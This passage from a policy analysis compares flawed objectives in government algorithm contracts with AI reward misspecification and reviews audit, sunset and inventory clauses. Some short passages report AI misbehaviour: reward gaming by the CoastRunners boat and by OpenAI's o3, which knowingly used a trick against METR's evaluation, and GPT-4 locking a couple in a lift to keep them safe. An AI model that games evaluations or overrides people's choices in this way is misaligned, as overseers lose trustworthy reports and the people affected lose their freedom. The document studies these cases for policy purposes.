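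In the United States, the two principles are of little help because the chatbot's answer is politically neutral and a single error does not prove a lack of reasonable efforts. The right to test is more useful. The agency could write 500 questions with known answers, including some about irregular income, and run them every week and after every update. If the chatbot got the questions about irregular income wrong, the agency could suspend it. But the clause permits such tests without requiring them, and the woman can't insist on them because she is not a party to the contract. OMB's stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, in memorandum M-25-21, apply only if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, and an agency could deny that mere advice meets that standard.

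In the European Union, the chatbot's classification would depend first on the purpose the provider states. If it is meant to tell people whether they qualify for benefits, there is a strong argument that it evaluates eligibility and is high-risk. If it is meant to give general information about benefits, it probably is not high-risk, and the main remaining duty is to make clear to claimants that they are dealing with a machine. Because claimants will ask the same questions either way, a provider has a reason to choose the second description, and a regulator would have to examine the chatbot's answers to see whether that description is accurate.

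Even a declared accuracy figure might not reveal the problem. Suppose 1,000 people ask the chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit, and 300 of them do:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 300 who qualify | 210 | 90 |
| 700 who do not qualify | 690 | 10 |

The chatbot is right 900 times out of 1,000, so its provider can truthfully declare 90 percent accuracy even though it turns away 30 percent of the people entitled to help. A buyer could prevent this by setting separate limits for the two kinds of error, in the annexes to the European model clauses or in the performance thresholds of an American order. The buyer would also need to test the chatbot with questions from real claimants, who often leave out the detail that determines the answer.

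## Do legal objectives fail in the way AI objectives fail?

A benefits chatbot that meets a 90 percent accuracy target while turning away 30 percent of the people entitled to help resembles the CoastRunners boat, which outscored human players without finishing the race. Several of the nine cases also scored well on a measure without achieving its purpose, and others failed for different reasons.

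| Case | Instrument | Stated objective | Target or metric | Left out | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US prisoners | Statute, delegated rules | Less reoffending | Arrest or return to prison within three years | Crime without arrest, arrest without crime | Wrong proxy |
| English exam grades | Ministerial direction | Grades that reflect ability | A spread of grades like earlier years' | A limit on how far one pupil could fall | Missing constraint |
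| Robodebt | Budget measure | Correct welfare payments | Dollars saved | Debts raised against people who owed nothing | One-sided error counting, and a broken law |
| Indiana and IBM | Contract | Efficient, accurate and timely decisions | Mostly speed and process | Accuracy, whose metrics never took effect | One-sided error counting |
| Education vendors | Contract | More learning | Test gains; in Los Angeles, a finished product | Learning outside the test | Gaming, in Texarkana |
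| Gunshot detection | Contract | Accurate alerts | Alerts as a share of alerts plus reported misses | False alarms | One-sided error counting |
| Dutch welfare checks | Statute (SyRI), pilot (Amsterdam) | Less fraud; fewer needless investigations | Secret indicators; an "investigation-worthy" label | Outside checks; a minimum improvement | Unknown for SyRI; use outside design conditions in Amsterdam |
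| French cameras | Pilot under a statute | Safer events | Eight detectable events | Missed incidents | Wrong proxy, one-sided error counting |
| Language-model terms | Contract clause, EU statute | Truthful answers; safe high-risk uses | Reasonable efforts; accuracy the provider declares | A minimum accuracy | None recorded yet |

Four rows show one-sided error counting. In Australia, Indiana and New York, governments counted errors that cost them money or drew complaints, such as unrecovered debts, late decisions and missed gunfire. The errors they ignored mostly harmed other people, including applicants with valid claims and residents whom police stopped after an alert. French operators counted false alarms, which wasted their time, but rarely looked for incidents the software had missed.

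### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every possible situation. Every real contract is incomplete, and AI researchers have used the idea to explain why rewards go wrong. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models. A complete contract with a model would have to specify the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt. No developer can write one, because there are too many situations and human values are hard to turn into a formula.

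Contracts between people usually work despite their gaps, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A caseworker whose manager tells her to clear a backlog knows that she may not shred the files, although nobody wrote that down. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points to the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. This law deals with vague instructions by giving agents the authority that the task reasonably implies, and by penalising agents who misbehave.

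The boat had no such background knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had some, since its answer to METR was that its trick was not what the user wanted, but it had used the trick anyway. Knowledge of the unwritten terms therefore doesn't ensure compliance with them. Penalties and professional norms also hold people to those terms, though not always, as Robodebt showed.

### Why paying for speed can cost accuracy

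Incomplete-contract theory explains why gaps exist. A second theory explains why effort shifts away from whatever the contract leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills and who may neglect their curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

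In the version with two tasks, the worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one. The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of x. The best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

- B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer.
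- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each kind of effort gets more costly to the worker as they do more of it.
- C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk.

The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each added unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

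Suppose an agency hires a vendor to decide benefit claims. It can count how quickly decisions come out, but it can't tell which ones are right. One more unit of effort on speed is worth $4 to the public, and one more unit on accuracy is worth $6. The same staff do both, so each extra unit on speed takes half a unit from accuracy (C₁₂ = 0.5 and C₂₂ = 1). Let C₁₁ be 1.25 and ignore risk. The best bonus is 4 − 6 × 0.5, or $1 per unit. An agency that looked only at the value of speed would pay $4:

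| Bonus per unit of speed | Effort on speed | Effort on accuracy | Value to the public | Vendor's extra cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | no change | no change | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | +1 | −0.5 | $4 − $3 = $1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $4 | +4 | −2 | $16 − $12 = $4 | $8 | −$4 |

With the $4 bonus, decisions come out much faster and the metric improves, but the total benefit to everyone is lower than with no bonus. If accuracy were worth $8 a unit, the best bonus would be zero. The bonus can reduce accuracy only because the example assumes that staff do some careful work without extra pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume of teachers.

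Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove, more generally, that the best contract pays a fixed wage if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and both tasks draw on the same attention. They suggest this is why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. Another remedy is to split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A welfare agency could pay a vendor by speed for scanning documents and leave every judgement about a claim to salaried staff. Indiana did this only partly, since state employees made the final decisions but call-centre workers still recommended denials.

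The model fits some of the cases better than others. In the federal experiment with education vendors, up to three-quarters of a firm's pay depended on results in the main tests, which is a strong incentive. IBM's penalties were tiny compared with its fees, and nothing in the record suggests that Australian officials earned a commission on debts. If targets distorted the officials' work, the pressure probably came through budgets, careers and managers' expectations. The model can treat these as part of α, but a contract doesn't show how strong they are.

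*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. In the model, the weight an agent gives each quality of its work is a weighted average of the quality's true importance and how much the evaluation rewards it. If the two count equally, a quality that nobody evaluates gets half the weight it should, and one rewarded at twice its true importance gets one and a half times the weight it should.

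They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 40 tools create at least 820. Five checks per tool would cover at most 91 percent of the 55 and 24 percent of the 820, though a welfare agency may care about only a few of the 820. The result also applies only to agents that allocate effort. A fixed scoresheet such as PATTERN doesn't, so with the older systems the theory applies to the people and companies around the software.

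### What courts, officials and renegotiation add

A court can decline to apply a rule when doing so would produce a senseless result. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show what can happen without that safeguard. They asked GPT-4 to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe.

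American judges have several ways to avoid such results. Under the absurdity doctrine, they can set aside a provision when applying it would produce an outcome no reasonable person could support. They can also strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone, and earlier rulings constrain how later judges interpret the law. Agencies can clarify a vague statute by writing detailed rules. He et al. tried two similar measures on AI, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the model how to interpret them. Across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, both measures made a panel of interpreters agree more often, though a panel can also agree on a bad reading.

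Some judges give a text's words priority over its purpose, and Indiana's supreme court used the contract's policy objectives mainly because the drafters had written them into the performance standards. Obeying the law is also only a minimum standard for a vendor, because the law leaves many questions of value open. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems.

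Unlike a program that only maximises a score, officials can also refuse a task that does not strictly fit the law's purpose. For this reason, the Paris police decided not to use their camera software to protect fibre-optic cables, even though it might have helped. Language models can refuse requests too, but the March 2026 draft of the US contract clause would have barred them from refusing on the basis of the vendor's own policies.

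Both law and AI allow objectives to be revised, so renegotiation separates them less than it may seem to. Indiana expanded IBM's contract eleven times, and AI developers change a reward after they see what it produces. In both fields, the people affected by errors seldom take part in these revisions. Welfare applicants in Indiana, for example, could sue the agency over its notices but could not ask for an accuracy metric.

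### How automation weakens these checks

Courts and tribunals mostly correct errors one case at a time, and software can create new cases faster than they can hear them. Under Robodebt, the department sent as many letters in a week as the number of files its officers had previously checked in a year. When a tribunal rejected income averaging, the department corrected that person's debt but kept using the rule.

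Speed also leaves less time to reconsider decisions. English pupils received all their A-level grades on a single morning, and few people had looked at individual results beforehand. A school that noticed an absurd grade could complain only after universities had begun to act on it.

In other cases nobody made the decision in the ordinary sense. Michigan's unemployment software issued thousands of fraud findings without human involvement, and the agency later reversed most of them. Adding a person does not necessarily solve this. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A manager who signs off on options that a system has chosen and framed may have only formal authority. The officer in Cannes had formal authority over every camera alarm but,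 with two arriving each minute, had time to think about very few of them.

Automation has advantages too. Prison staff who scored federal prisoners by hand often got the risk level wrong, until the Bureau of Prisons automated the calculation. And when a fixed rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for everyone. Once the Australian government conceded that income averaging was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts and refund them. That would have been much harder if thousands of officers had each made their own mistakes.

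### When nobody in government chose the objective

The comparison with AI rewards assumes somebody wrote an objective and got it wrong, but governments often buy systems with an objective already built in. Mulligan and Bamberger give an example from 2002, when the US Department of Agriculture used software to look for fraud in food-stamp purchases. The software flagged large purchases made minutes apart and totals in even dollars, and the department disqualified several grocery shops that mainly served Muslim East African immigrants. Many customers shopped in groups of two or three, so their purchases came close together. They often lacked transport, so they made fewer trips and bought more each time. They ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of the pound, and sometimes bought a whole goat. The software applied one model of normal shopping to the whole country. Using one model instead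 of several was a policy choice, but it looked like a technical detail.

PredPol, a product that dozens of US police departments bought to predict where crime would occur, has a similar choice built in. It applies a model of earthquakes to crime, in which one event sets off others nearby. Departments adopted this theory of crime when they bought the product, generally without any public process.

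US law requires federal agencies to seek public comment on most new rules but not on contracts. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policy, which would mean consulting experts, giving reasons and letting the public respond. A court could then reject a choice that the agency could not justify. They also want software to show its users which value judgements it contains, so that staff can challenge them.

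That remedy works only if somebody notices the purchase. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that cities most often acquired AI without a competitive tender. Staff used free subscriptions, or used purchasing cards to buy tools priced below the threshold for review. Companies donated systems, and vendors added AI features to software already in use. Some cities joined a contract that another government had negotiated, often without changing the terms.

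Formal purchases also had problems. Vendors often refused to share information about training data or about accuracy for different groups, citing intellectual property. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Another city's gunshot detection vendor provided no evaluation of the system's performance and no advice on how to do one, so the staff had to invent their own metrics. Several employees regretted a contract only after the system was running and the harm had appeared.

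Some cities had more control. Three had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools. In one city whose policy required this review, an official rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it.

The sample is small and leans towards large cities, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts. "Most often" is based on employees' reports rather than a count of purchases. But the cities that agreed to take part may well pay more attention to AI than average, in which case the usual level of oversight is even lower.

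### How much of this is hindsight?

Choosing cases with a public record favours failures. The table's five types of failure are also so broad that a determined reader could fit almost any bad outcome into one of them.

One way to guard against this is to ask whether someone who had read only the legal text could have predicted the failure. In four of the nine cases, they fairly clearly could have. The formula in New York's contract rewards a false alarm as much as a real detection. In Texarkana, the company that wrote the lessons earned more if test scores rose. The letter on English grades called for a familiar national spread and set no limit on the harm to any one pupil. Indiana's contract delayed its accuracy metrics until the new system covered the whole state.

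Robodebt fails this test because a reader of the budget would have seen an ambitious savings figure, but not the income averaging or the legal advice against it. The law already set the right limit, and officials broke it. A better-drafted savings target might have reduced the temptation, but would not have stopped officials who were willing to mislead an ombudsman. The closest parallel in AI is a model that cheats after its user has told it not to.

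Some of the other problems were ordinary errors. The first version of PATTERN had wrong weights because of mistakes in its data. Los Angeles hired a company that ran out of money. Amsterdam's pilot was too small to show whether its model was biased. These problems can be explained without misspecified objectives, so rewording the targets would not fix them.

Disputed aims are harder to deal with. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the city scoring applicants at all, not to how it had described fraud detection. Congress never settled how many extra arrests it would accept in exchange for releasing more prisoners early, and it may have been unable to. He et al. note that vague wording helps a law to pass, because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. A computer needs a number, so someone, often a civil servant or a vendor, later has to settle the question that the legislators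 avoided.

AI developers face the same difficulty when they ask the public for rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project organised one such exercise with about 1,000 American adults. One proposal was that AI should accept people of every race, religion and sexual orientation, and another was that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Better wording alone would not reconcile the people behind those proposals.

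### Working out what a rule values

If the text does not settle an aim, it is sometimes possible to infer one from the people a programme favours. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, start from the fact that a programme may put a group first for two quite different reasons. The group may gain more from the help, or the programme may count its welfare for more. They write the value of helping household i as:

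ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) · (Σⱼ bⱼΔvᵢⱼ + a)

Here Δvᵢⱼ is how much the programme changes outcome j for that household, such as health or spending, and bⱼ is how much the programme values that outcome. The term a is any value the programme places on helping the household regardless of results. The weight w(xᵢ) depends on household characteristics such as income. The researchers first estimate how much each kind of household gains, then find the weights that best explain how the programme ranked households.

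Suppose a grant raises a rural family's spending by $30 a month and an urban family's by $10, and the programme ranks the two families equally. If only spending matters, the programme values an extra dollar of spending by the urban family three times as much as one by the rural family, even though the ranking looks neutral.

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying poor households in 1997. Because the programme randomly chose which of 506 villages would join first, the researchers could measure its effects on spending, children's sick days and missed school. Judged by the ranking alone, an indigenous household counted about 1.8 times as much as a similar non-indigenous household. But indigenous households also gained much more from the money. After allowing for that, their implied weight was about 0.84 times that of other households.

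The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) reports that respondents broadly shared the programme's implied priorities, such as its preference for poorer and larger families, but wanted indigenous households to count for more. A critic who saw only the ranking could have accused the programme of favouring indigenous households too much.

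The method recovers the values that would explain a ranking, which may differ from what officials intended, particularly if they misjudged who would benefit. It also treats unmeasured outcomes as having no value or no effect, and it needs good estimates of who gains, preferably from a randomised trial. Applying it to the First Step Act would require knowing how much early release helps different groups of prisoners and how much crime follows, but PATTERN's validations measure only how well the scores predict arrest.

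## Which review, sunset and audit clauses changed anything?

A planned check on a system has the least effect if it only produces a published report. It has more effect if somebody then corrects the system, and the most if an authority stops the system or lets it lapse. Stopping a system is not always the best outcome, since some systems only need a repair.

The nine cases reached these points:

| Case | Clause or check | Furthest result |
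|---|---|---|
| US prisoners | Yearly validation | Corrected: researchers found wrong weights and the department replaced them |
| English exam grades | None in the minister's direction | Ofqual withdrew the grades after a public outcry; the official review came later |
| Robodebt | None in the budget measure; an Ombudsman's inquiry | A report, which ministers cited as proof that the scheme was lawful |
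| Indiana and IBM | Performance standards and a right to terminate | Stopped |
| Education vendors | One-year limit on the federal experiment, with an evaluation | Not continued |
| Gunshot detection | City audits from outside the contracts | Reports; New York's police signed a renewal anyway |
| Dutch welfare checks | SyRI: a duty to report outcomes; Amsterdam: a pilot with two criteria | A court stopped SyRI; the city stopped its pilot |
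| French cameras | End date and evaluation | A report, then a lapse of about a year |
| Language-model terms | The government's right to test | Too recent to tell |

In five of the nine cases, a planned check led to the system being corrected or ended. Robodebt, SyRI and England's grading algorithm ended because of lawsuits or public anger. Even the successful prison validations corrected only the calculation. The target was still arrest, because nobody had asked the researchers to choose a different one.

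### Audits by outsiders

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government carries out its policies, has examined government algorithms repeatedly. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it reported that it could analyse the algorithms it examined, so they were not black boxes. But the government had no list of basic requirements to judge them against, so the Court wrote one in consultation with agencies. Amsterdam later drew on that list for Smart Check.

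The Court then tested nine algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and found that six failed at least one basic requirement. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The other three failed because of weak computer controls at the agencies that handle business support, housing benefit and state pensions. The Court had picked algorithms with a large impact or a high risk, so the failure rate is weak evidence about Dutch algorithms in general.

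The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings. Two years later the Court surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 past and present AI systems and had not weighed the risks of more than half. Only 5 percent were in the national Algorithm Register. These were mostly different systems, so the survey can't show whether the six agencies fixed their faults, but it suggests that the requirements had not spread far. In February 2026 the probation service was in trouble for using error-ridden algorithms to assess whether prisoners would reoffend (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

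The Court also warned that stopping an algorithm has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private employers, but it is useful here because several groups have measured compliance with it. Since July 2023 an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about it. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law does not require the employer to stop using the tool, whatever the audit finds. It also leaves the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

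Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the first six months. A Cornell study of 391 employers found audit reports from 18, or about 5 percent. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits and about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies.

A missing report does not prove a breach, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the low number of reports is due in part to this discretion and in part to many employers not recording applicants' race and gender. Enforcement depends on complaints, but rejected applicants have little way of knowing that an unaudited tool was used.

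The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The bias audits themselves have mostly produced reports, but the agency committed to adopting most of the state auditors' recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

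### Inventories and impact assessments

An inventory requires less work from an agency than an audit, since the agency only has to list its systems. For an impact assessment, the agency must also consider how a system could affect people. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels, and to publish the result. Systems at higher levels are subject to stricter requirements, such as outside review and a final decision by a human.

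By 2024 Canadian departments had published only a couple of dozen assessments, although researchers at Western University had counted about 300 automated tools in the federal government. Many of those tools may fall outside the directive, which exempts older systems and those not used in decisions about people. It is hard to find an assessment that stopped a project, but a department that dropped a project after a bad draft assessment would have had nothing to publish. The clearest effect was on the directive itself, which the Treasury Board issued and must review regularly. In 2023 the board extended it to systems that affect the government's own staff.

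New York State passed a law in December 2024 requiring disclosure of automated tools used by its agencies. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the period from January 2019 to November 2024 and found "no inventory of what AI the state is using", according to a statement reposted by New York Public Personnel Law (2025), though agencies were already using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls and catch fraudulent licence applications. The audit period ended the month before the law passed, so the audit can't show whether the law closed the gap. New York City has published a yearly list of tools for longer, and the March 2026 edition included a record number. But the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to a 2026 state audit (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)).

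Self-reporting can reveal little, as it did in California. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list every "high-risk" automated system in state government. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and reported in 2025 that none had one. Yet California's prisons used a score to predict reoffending, and its unemployment agency had used software to screen claims for fraud during the pandemic. Agencies could argue that a person made the final decision in each case, so the list was empty and no agency had to change a system.

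The US federal inventory is much fuller. For 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). But descriptions are typically one sentence long, as Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* observes, and entries can come late. Homeland Security first listed Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records, in January 2026, about eight months after agents began using it. The news site 404 Media had already reported on the app, according to FedScoop.

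### The order to stop by April 2026

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), required more than disclosure. It gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply minimum safeguards to every "high-impact" use of AI. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply.

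Memorandum M-24-10, from the Biden administration, contained an earlier version of this rule, which told agencies to stop non-compliant uses after 1 December 2024. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), agencies had by then identified 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety. OMB gave extensions of up to a year to 206 of them, or 91 percent. It reasonably considered whether a shutdown would interrupt critical services, but after the extensions the deadline applied to few uses. M-25-21 replaced the earlier memorandum before those extensions ran out and set a new deadline four months after the last of them would have ended.

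Agencies were still far from ready in early 2026. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment (MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*).

M-25-21 leaves an agency several lawful ways to keep a system without all the safeguards. The agency can decide that the system is not high-impact, because its output is not "a principal basis" for a decision. It can run the system as a limited pilot. Or its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and returned to Homeland Security in July for *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory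 raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Between them, the two articles give examples of almost every possible response:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Added safeguards, at least on paper | Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 uses |
| Retired or withdrew the system | Veterans Affairs withdrew or retired four uses; the State Department retired one; Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired two |
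| Relabelled it as not high-impact | The Department of Energy, for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot; the Environmental Protection Agency, for a records system; the border agency, for a traveller identity app |
| Moved it back to a pilot | ICE, for a licence-plate reader in operation since September 2025 |
| Waived a safeguard | One use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Gave no public update in April | Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security |

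The Department of Labor also said it had paused or discontinued every AI use that did not meet the requirements. It did not name those uses, and its previous inventory had no risk labels, so outsiders can't count them.

The most notable retirement was the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Like PATTERN, it predicted a person's future conduct from their record, but no law required it to be validated every year. Homeland Security gave no reason for retiring it. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied the inventories at Brookings, guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. If she is right, the retirement had little to do with the deadline.

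The relabelling is more worrying than the single waiver. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. A decision that a use is not high-impact also needs a written explanation and a public summary, but it removes all the minimum safeguards. When the border agency relabelled its traveller app, it gave no public justification and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Across the government, agencies determined that 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were not high-impact, even though each belonged to a category presumed to be (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

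Some of those decisions are surely right. A search tool for old documents doesn't need an appeals process. The Transportation Security Administration also moved one of its screening tools the other way, into the high-impact category. But the agency with the most to lose from the label also decides whether to apply it. The Netherlands Court of Audit noticed the same incentive to classify systems as low risk.

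Later guidance has made the requirements easier to avoid. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact (Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson (2026), *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the waivers have no expiry date, and that officials who hold an "off switch" for a rule are not really bound by it. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so a waiver of M-25-21's safeguards should still need to be certified each year, but the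 department's own bans do not appear to have that protection.

### What end dates achieve

The experience of US states with sunset laws is discouraging, even though an end date ought to make a report harder to ignore. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state boards expired unless legislators renewed them after a review. About three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s, but around a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and abolished few important agencies.

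In 2001 Congress also set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and kept renewing the other two. Those two lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate had not agreed on a renewal, and an attempt to revive them stalled that May after President Trump threatened a veto. The expiry date eventually ended two of the powers, but because of a political dispute rather than an evaluation that found them useless.

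The legal scholar Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) offers an explanation that fits both examples. Opponents of a permanent law need a majority to repeal it, while supporters of a temporary law need a majority to keep it. The renewal vote gives legislators a chance to use new evidence, but it doesn't supply the evidence or oblige them to read it. Another legal scholar, Sofia Ranchordás, therefore distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, which tests a rule on a limited scale and so needs an evaluation planned from the start. France's camera law was meant to combine the two, and both houses backed an extension despite an inconclusive evaluation.

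### Four features that separate the clauses

The checks differ in who holds the data, whether anyone defined success beforehand, whether results arrive in time and what happens by default:

| Check | Who holds the data | Success defined beforehand | Results before the deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison score validation | Justice Department, which gives it to outside researchers | No pass mark | No deadline | Scoring continues |
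| Dutch audit of nine algorithms | Agencies, with an independent auditor examining them | A list of requirements | No deadline | The algorithm keeps running |
| Canadian directive | The department | Duties for each impact level | Assessment due before launch | The department decides |
| Local Law 144 | Employers and vendors | No pass mark | Audit due every year | The tool stays in use |
| M-25-21 | The agency | A list of safeguards, but no performance level | Often late | The use must stop, if the agency calls it high-impact |
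| Federal education experiment | The funding agency and its contractors | A guaranteed gain per pupil | Final report a year after teaching ended | The contracts end |
| French cameras | Police and transport operators | No | Yes, by less than three months | The power ends |

Whether a system stops seems to depend mostly on whether it ends or continues by default. The French trial and the education experiment ended on schedule without anyone having to prove they had failed. When a system continues by default, even a damning audit changes something only if the agency running the system chooses to act, and the usual result is a correction or a promise. M-25-21 has the stronger default in its text, but an agency can avoid it by changing a label. Stop rules would be harder to avoid if someone outside the agency had to approve the label.

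Whether anyone finds a fault seems to depend most on access to data. The researchers who found PATTERN's wrong weights had the developers' data and code. In New York, one reviewer found one possible breach among 32 companies, while another found 17 among the same companies. By contrast, self-reported inventories mainly reveal what agencies already wanted to disclose.

Defining success in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. The Netherlands Court of Audit could fail six algorithms because it had written down the requirements first. Supporters and opponents of the French cameras, by contrast, could both cite the same evaluation. Few contracts contain anything like the Dutch requirements. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) found that only 2.4 percent of the provisions in AI contracts from California, Florida and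 Utah dealt with fairness and accountability, while 77 percent were boilerplate. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide* offers model wording for riskier systems in criminal justice. It recommends that contracts specify success criteria for a pilot, require independent validation and give outside experts a right to audit. It also recommends a right to refuse updates that change the level of risk, which would be useful in the language-model contracts.

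Timing is the easiest of the four to get right, yet drafters often get it wrong, as Congress did with the First Step Act's lapsed reporting duty. Evidence about whether people reoffend or pupils learn takes time to emerge, so a drafter has to either set a later deadline or choose a measure that is available sooner.

### How weak the evidence is

These comparisons rest on a handful of checks that differ in many other ways, and nobody assigned the clauses at random. A government that doubts a system may be more willing to give it an end date, and that doubt could explain both the clause and the decision to end the system. Chicago's mayor had campaigned against ShotSpotter, so he might well have dropped it without the inspector general's report.

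Veterans Affairs dropped about 4 percent of its high-impact AI uses around the federal stop rule's deadline, withdrawing or retiring four and keeping 90. Agencies routinely drop AI tools, so this is no sign that the deadline made them drop more. They had already marked roughly 9 percent of all uses in the 2025 federal inventory as retired, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 9 percent includes less important projects.

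It is also possible to underestimate audit clauses, because an official who expects an audit may fix a system beforehand or never buy it, which leaves no record. There is good evidence from outside AI that audits can work this way. In an experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken told a random selection of Indonesian villages that government auditors would definitely check their road projects, while others faced the usual chance of about 4 percent. The guarantee of an audit reduced missing spending by around eight percentage points. However, those auditors were checking money and materials, which is easier than judging whether a risk score is fair.

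OMB could run a comparable test by randomly selecting some of the uses that agencies have relabelled, telling the agencies which ones, and then having outsiders check them. If agencies restored the high-impact label or the missing safeguards more often for those uses than for the rest, the difference would show the effect of expecting an outside check.
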